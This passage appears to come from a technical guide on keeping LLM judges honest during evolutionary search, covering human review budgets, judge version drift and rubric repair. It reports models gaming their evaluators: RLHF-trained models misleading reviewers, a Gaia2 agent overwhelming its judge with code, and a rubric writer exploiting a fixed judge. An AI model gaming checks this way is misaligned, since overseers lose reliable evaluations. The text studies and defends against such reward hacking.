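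Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog. They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. When the three reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose.

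They didn't repeat the human study, so their rerun doesn't show how often people would approve the new model's mistakes. It also doesn't change the finding that people approved the original models' wrong answers more often after training. The dispute is about how readily ordinary training produces wrong answers that people approve. An evolutionary search has the same flaw if its judge scores summaries or reports without seeing the sources.

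### Helping reviewers notice faults

Reviewers need time as well as access to the source. In the reading task, reviewers had the passage but only three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,800 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so people could answer these questions given enough time.

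Experience alone didn't solve the problem. Many of Wen and colleagues' reviewers were teachers, writers, editors or computer science students, and all had practised on warm-up examples. The study didn't compare reviewers of different ability, so more expert reviewers might have done better.

Checklists might help but are less well tested. Wen and colleagues asked only whether an answer was correct and left open whether more detailed questions would help. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators skimmed, matched keywords and filled in gaps in fluent answers. A checklist item such as "cites evidence" could encourage these habits, so a more useful item would require the reviewer to open three citations and find the quoted sentences.

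If reviewers recognize an exploit only with probability s, the upper limit on the exploit rate from a clean sample has to be divided by s. Reviewers caught only about 35% of the wrong answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model. At that rate, 60 apparently clean outputs give a limit of 14% rather than 4.9%, and a 5% limit takes about 170 clean outputs. A team can estimate s by slipping outputs with known faults into the sample, though faults from the search itself may be harder to spot.

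### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team can afford to have people read 300 outputs during a search of 25 generations. This is one reasonable way to divide them:

| When | Outputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 30 random | Measure the judge's initial error and practise the review |
| Generations 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 15 each: 5 top scorers, 5 disputed, 5 random | Find exploits before they spread |
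| After generation 25 | 60 random | Limit the exploit rate and correct the judge's average |
| After generation 25 | 75 early and late pairs, matched for length | Test whether people prefer the late work |

The 75 pairs give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If the team cares more about rare but serious faults than about average quality, it should move readings from the pairs to the random sample. If a held-out judge's score stalls, the team should run the next check early. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for each program review. At that rate, 300 reviews would cost $2,700, and specialists in law or medicine would cost far more.

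Checks during the search need to be frequent because exploits can spread quickly. Under pairwise selection in a large population, an exploit that always wins grows from 1% of candidates to 27% in five generations.

A single serious fault can justify pausing the search. If a reviewer finds an invented source in a candidate that is about to become a parent, and a second reviewer confirms it, the team should pause and look for the same fault in related candidates. The team doesn't need to know exactly how common the fault is, because the search will copy it if the judge rewards it. One reviewer's dislike of a candidate's style is not enough reason to pause. A milder fault, such as repeated praise for the user, might be enough if it appears in two of the five top scorers and was absent at the start of the search.

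If the team checks win rates repeatedly, each check needs a stricter threshold. Five independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Setting the threshold at 1% for each check reduces this to about 5%. If the later winner wins most of the judge's comparisons but only about half of people's, more generations are unlikely to be worth running, and the team should keep the earlier winner unless a larger comparison favours the later one. People who weren't involved in the earlier checks should make that final comparison, since the search may already have adapted to what the first reviewers rejected.

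## Rewriting the judge while the search runs

When reviewers confirm an exploit, the team can keep the judge fixed or revise it. With a fixed judge, every score in the run stays comparable, but the exploit keeps its advantage in each new generation. A revised judge can remove that advantage, but a 7 from the revised judge may not mean the same as a 7 from the old one.

### What a new judge does to old scores

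Even a routine upgrade to the judge model can change which candidates a search selects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how the old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same machine learning research proposals, 220 for two of the models and 300 for Mistral. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations, and the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed.

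| Judge | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 (could be zero) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 59% |

A search that breeds from the top 30% would have replaced many of its parents after each judge upgrade. Some of this turnover is noise, because the judges' output was partly random. Picking proposals at random would have replaced 70% of the parents on average. Mistral came close to 70% because its newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The newer version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its scores separated good from bad normally when it judged code reviews.

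Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change:

- If all the scores move by about the same amount, convert the old scores to the new scale.
- If the order changes, rescore the old candidates, because no formula can separate two candidates that used to have the same score.
- If the new judge gives almost everything the same score, don't use it.

They estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of sound and flawed proposals can show which change has occurred. A deliberate revision that closes an exploit should move candidates that use it below those that don't, so converting old scores is not enough after such a revision.

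### Rescoring the old candidates

A team can put all its candidates back on one scale after each revision:

1. Test the revised judge on a fixed set of outputs that people have scored, together with every exploit that reviewers have confirmed. It should mark the exploits down and rank the other outputs at least as well as the old judge did.
2. Have it rescore the whole current population, including candidates that elitism has carried over.
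3. Have it rescore the archived winner of each earlier generation.
4. Select parents on the new scores only. If an archived winner now beats the current population, put it back in.
5. Store the judge's model version, prompt and rubric with every score.

Rescoring a population of 100 and 25 archived winners takes 125 calls, little more than one ordinary generation. In the following invented example, a team revised the judge after generation 20, when reviewers noticed that the winner contained a lot of self-praise.

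| Winner of generation | Score recorded at the time | Score from the revised judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 (old judge) | 4.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 (old judge) | 6.3 |
| 20 | 8.4 (old judge) | 5.9 |
| 30 | 6.8 (revised judge) | 6.8 |

The revised judge's scores suggest that the winner of generation 20 was already worse than the winner of generation 10, and that generation 30 produced the best candidate so far. The recorded scores suggest that the search got worse after generation 20. Without rescoring, elitism would also have kept the self-praising winner in the population.

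A commercial judge can change without the team's involvement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that one version upgrade moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. During the study, a provider also cut off the researchers' access to another version. A team that plans to switch judges should have both versions score the same outputs while it can still use both. In that audit, rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of five shifts.

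Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses a similar fixed set to tell whether a falling score comes from worse outputs or a changed judge. People score the set once, and the current judge rescores items from it at regular intervals. The items never change, so only a change in the judge can alter its average gap from the human scores. The test works like a series of bets that the gap has changed. A stake starts at 1, and after each rescoring the program multiplies it by

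1 + λ(q₀ − g).

Here g is the new gap between judge and human, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, q₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the result is known. This version tests whether the judge has become stricter, and reversing the sign tests whether it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. By contrast, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing changed. Li's method detected a silent switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

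People also revise their criteria as they grade outputs, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls "criteria drift". This is a good reason to revise a judge, because reading the outputs can reveal requirements nobody had thought to write down. But if reviewers change their criteria partway through a search, they need to regrade the fixed set too, or its scores will mix two standards.

### Six attempts to improve one judge

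Wahi tried to bring a judge's ratings of 54 software projects closer to a set of reference ratings by changing the judge's prompt in each round. The table shows how many projects received exactly the reference rating, and the average error on the five-point scale.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
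| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric brought no gain in exact agreement. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording but reversed the order of the judge's output, putting the reasons before the score. A language model writes its output in sequence, so if the score comes first, the reasons that follow can only justify it. Soumik's tests support putting the reasons first, since asking for analysis before the verdict made four of five judges more accurate on LLMBar.

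The gain is only five projects over the fifth round and three over the first. Each figure comes from a single run, although reruns seldom changed Wahi's results by more than one case. The table mostly measures agreement with the model that supplied 39 of the reference ratings. On the other 15 projects, that model's ratings were within 0.3 points of senior engineers' ratings on average.

The same limitation affects Wahi's evidence of overfitting. The prompt matched 80% of the 15 human-rated projects but only 51.9% of all 54, so it must have matched 16 of the other 39, about 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to tuning on too few projects. But people rated only those 15, so some of the drop may come from faults in the model's ratings of the other 39.

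None of the six rounds tested whether the judge had become harder to exploit, because nobody ran a search against it. Better agreement is only weak evidence that a judge is harder to exploit, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin's experiments showed.

### Patching one exploit

*Gaia2* describes a style check that stopped an agent from overwhelming its judge with code. The check was added to fix a single exploit, which arose in reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search. In the affected tasks, the agent looks up information on a simulated phone, such as which contact appears most often in the user's calendar, and a judge compares its message to the user with a reference answer. One such message contained nested "if" conditions instead of the contact's name and gave the user no useful information.

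The check works the same way for every task. The researchers report that it also prevented further exploits, but they give no rates from before or after the change. A general rule against messages that look like code is harder to get around than a ban on one string, but another exploit can still replace the blocked one, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

The Gaia2 team also shows how to test a revised evaluator. They altered correct sequences of actions, some in ways that should make them fail and some in ways that should not, and checked the verdicts. These tests cover only faults that someone has anticipated, so the team also labelled 450 agent runs by hand. Their evaluator, which uses code to check exact details such as email addresses and a judge only for free text, agreed with 98% of the labels, compared with 72% for a single judge that assessed each run as a whole. The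 runs came from models making ordinary attempts at the benchmark, so the 98% may not hold for an agent trained to satisfy the evaluator.

### Repairing the criteria in advance

RubricArmor looks for exploits before any training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric for a question about the capital of France that checks only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method searches for such answers and revises the rubric to catch them:

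1. A model writes a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for the task, similar to MADE's requirements.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the task, and describes the defect.
3. A verifier checks that the answer really gets full marks.
4. A quality judge, which sees the task, the answer and the alleged defect but not the rubric, decides whether the defect is present and serious.
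5. If it is, a repair agent makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
6. The team's program accepts the change only if the answer now loses marks and a review agent finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. The attacker and the repair agent can consult a record of earlier attacks and repairs, which helps them avoid undoing a previous fix.

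Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini apply the rubrics to nine sets of paired answers where the better answer was already known. With the repaired rubrics, it picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% with rubrics written in one step and 74.0% with the strongest rival method. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric on JudgeBench), so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

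Average accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed answer. On one set of difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 74.7% with the original rubrics to 69.1%, so repairing imaginary faults can make a rubric worse. The full method uses the quality judge to guard against this, but the same model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a mistake it makes in all four roles can still enter the rubric.

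The team then used the rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning for three small Qwen models. GPT-4.1 judged the results on three general benchmarks, and RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin over the strongest rival. On AlpacaEval with length control, for example, it scored 24.3% against 22.8% for the smallest model and 42.4% against 42.2% for the newest. RubricArmor also had the highest average for all three models on the hard part of HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 applied criteria written by physicians. No human judges compared the trained models' answers.

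The rubric stays fixed once training starts, so all the scores in a run are comparable. An evolutionary search could use a rubric repaired in this way as its fitness function. But the repairs cover only exploits that the attacker wrote, and a long search may find others.

### Evolving the answers and the criteria together

A fixed rubric also becomes less informative as candidates improve. If a share p of candidates meets a yes-or-no criterion, that criterion adds variance to their scores in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them meet it and about 0.01 when 99% do. *EvoRubrics* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning and has a second model write new criteria during each training step. But changing the rubric can raise the average score without any improvement in the answers. If a set of answers meets six criteria out of ten, and a revision drops two of the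 four that they fail, the score rises from 60% to 75%.

*DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent this. It evolves two sets of written instructions, one for answering questions and one for writing a rubric for each question, while the models' weights stay the same. Each search has one parent and one offspring at a time, as in Wahi's loop.

A revision of the answering instructions has to raise the average rubric score on a separate set of questions by more than a set margin, with the rubrics held constant. A revision of the rubric-writing instructions has to pass two audits that ignore this average:

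- **Coverage.** An auditor reads the question and the rubric, but no answers, and rates how completely the rubric covers the task.
- **Near ties.** The program finds pairs of answers with almost equal rubric scores. An auditor picks the better answer without seeing the rubric, and only then reads the rubric to explain what it missed. The measure is the share of such pairs in which a new rubric gives the preferred answer a clear lead.

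The program tests the revision on questions that the model writing it hasn't seen. It accepts the revision if at least one of the two measures improves by a set margin and neither falls by more than a small tolerance.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran a coupled version that accepted a change to the rubric-writing instructions if it raised the current answers' average score. They also ran SkillOpt, which evolves the answering instructions but keeps the rubric-writing instructions fixed. The table shows average scores out of 100 on five benchmarks covering medicine, creative and other writing, and research questions. Each benchmark's official grader scored the final answers, using criteria the search had not used.

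| Model | No optimization | Fixed rubric instructions | Coupled | DecoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 65.0 |

DecoEvo had the highest score in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The coupled version did worse than fixed rubric instructions in 13 of them, and worse than no optimization in seven. On HealthBench, the coupled version's final answers scored 89.1 out of 100 on its own rubrics while the official score was falling.

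On HealthBench with GPT-4o, DecoEvo used 1.89 times as many tokens as SkillOpt. But giving SkillOpt the same token budget raised its score by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.6 for DecoEvo. DecoEvo's rubrics also contained 51% of the official HealthBench criteria, compared with 38% for SkillOpt and 32% for the coupled version.

The main weakness is that one model fills every role during the search. The near-tie audit also uses this model to judge answers that are close in quality, where even a small bias can decide the choice. If the model is biased toward longer answers, the audit may add criteria that reward length. The official graders offer limited protection against this because, as Mahmoud and colleagues noted, HealthBench gives most of its weight to content that should be present.

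### How co-evolution goes wrong

Researchers who evolve two competing populations, such as simulated predators and prey, have long known that both can keep changing without getting better. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) lists three common failures, all of which could affect a judge that evolves along with the candidates.

One risk of rewriting the judge during the search is cycling, where fixing one exploit brings back an earlier one. Suppose a team notices padded answers and adds a criterion for brevity. Short answers that leave out important warnings then start to win, so the team replaces the criterion with one for completeness, and the padding returns. The team could detect the cycle by keeping every confirmed exploit as a permanent test.

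Scoring every archived winner with every saved version of the judge also reveals cycling. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes a similar method, in which each competitor faces opponents from earlier and later generations. In the padding example, the latest winner would score well with the original and current judges but badly with the one that rewarded brevity. A low score from an old judge may come from a fault in that judge that the team has since fixed, so it is not always a bad sign.

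The other two failures are disengagement and overspecialization. In disengagement, one side gets so far ahead that selection can't separate better candidates from worse ones, because the criteria have become so strict that every candidate fails or so easy that every candidate passes. Overspecialization means adapting to the current opponent while losing general ability, as when candidates meet the latest criteria but do poorly on the rest.

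Criteria can also drift towards whatever earns the rubric writer a reward. In *EvoLM* (2026), a model learned to write rubrics through reinforcement learning while the judge that applied them stayed fixed. For one mathematics question, the model put the expected answer into a single criterion worth 80% of the marks, because this worked best with that judge. The rubric is efficient if the expected answer is right, but if that answer is wrong, it rewards responses that make the same mistake.

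In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and the model it trains can settle into a new form of exploitation that is harder to detect. Scores from inside the loop can't reveal this, so each method needs a fixed anchor outside it. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps a fixed set of basic criteria beside the evolving ones. *ARCO* (2026), which scores each step of an agent's work, requires the step scores to add up to the task's observed outcome. It also keeps the rubrics close to their original language because they could otherwise degenerate into meaningless text. *SkillCoach* (2026) compares its evolved rubrics with key points written by people. Coverage of those points rose from 71.6% to 83.7%, as measured by a judge from a different model family than the model that wrote the rubrics.

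| Method | What changes | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Wahi's calibration | The judge's prompt | Ratings of 54 projects, 15 of them by people |
| *Gaia2* | The judge's checks | Reference actions and labels from people |
| RubricArmor | The rubric, before training | A quality judge that never sees the rubric |
| DecoEvo | The rubric-writing instructions | A public description of the task, and an auditor's choices made without the rubric |
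| *EvoRubric* | Additional criteria | Basic criteria that stay fixed |
| *ARCO* | Criteria for each step | The observed outcome of the task |
| *SkillCoach* | Criteria for the agent's process | Key points from people, used to check the result |

An observed outcome is the strongest of these anchors, but essays and research proposals rarely have one. The anchors in RubricArmor and DecoEvo depend on a language model's assessments, so they can have the same faults as the judge they correct. Fixed criteria can't drift, but they may leave out something important from the start.

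When a search has no measurable outcome, a cautious plan is to freeze the judge for perhaps five generations at a time and revise it only between these blocks. The decision to accept a revision should depend on the human-scored outputs and the confirmed exploits, never on whether the current population scores higher under the revised judge. Accepting revisions on that basis made Chen and colleagues' coupled version fail.
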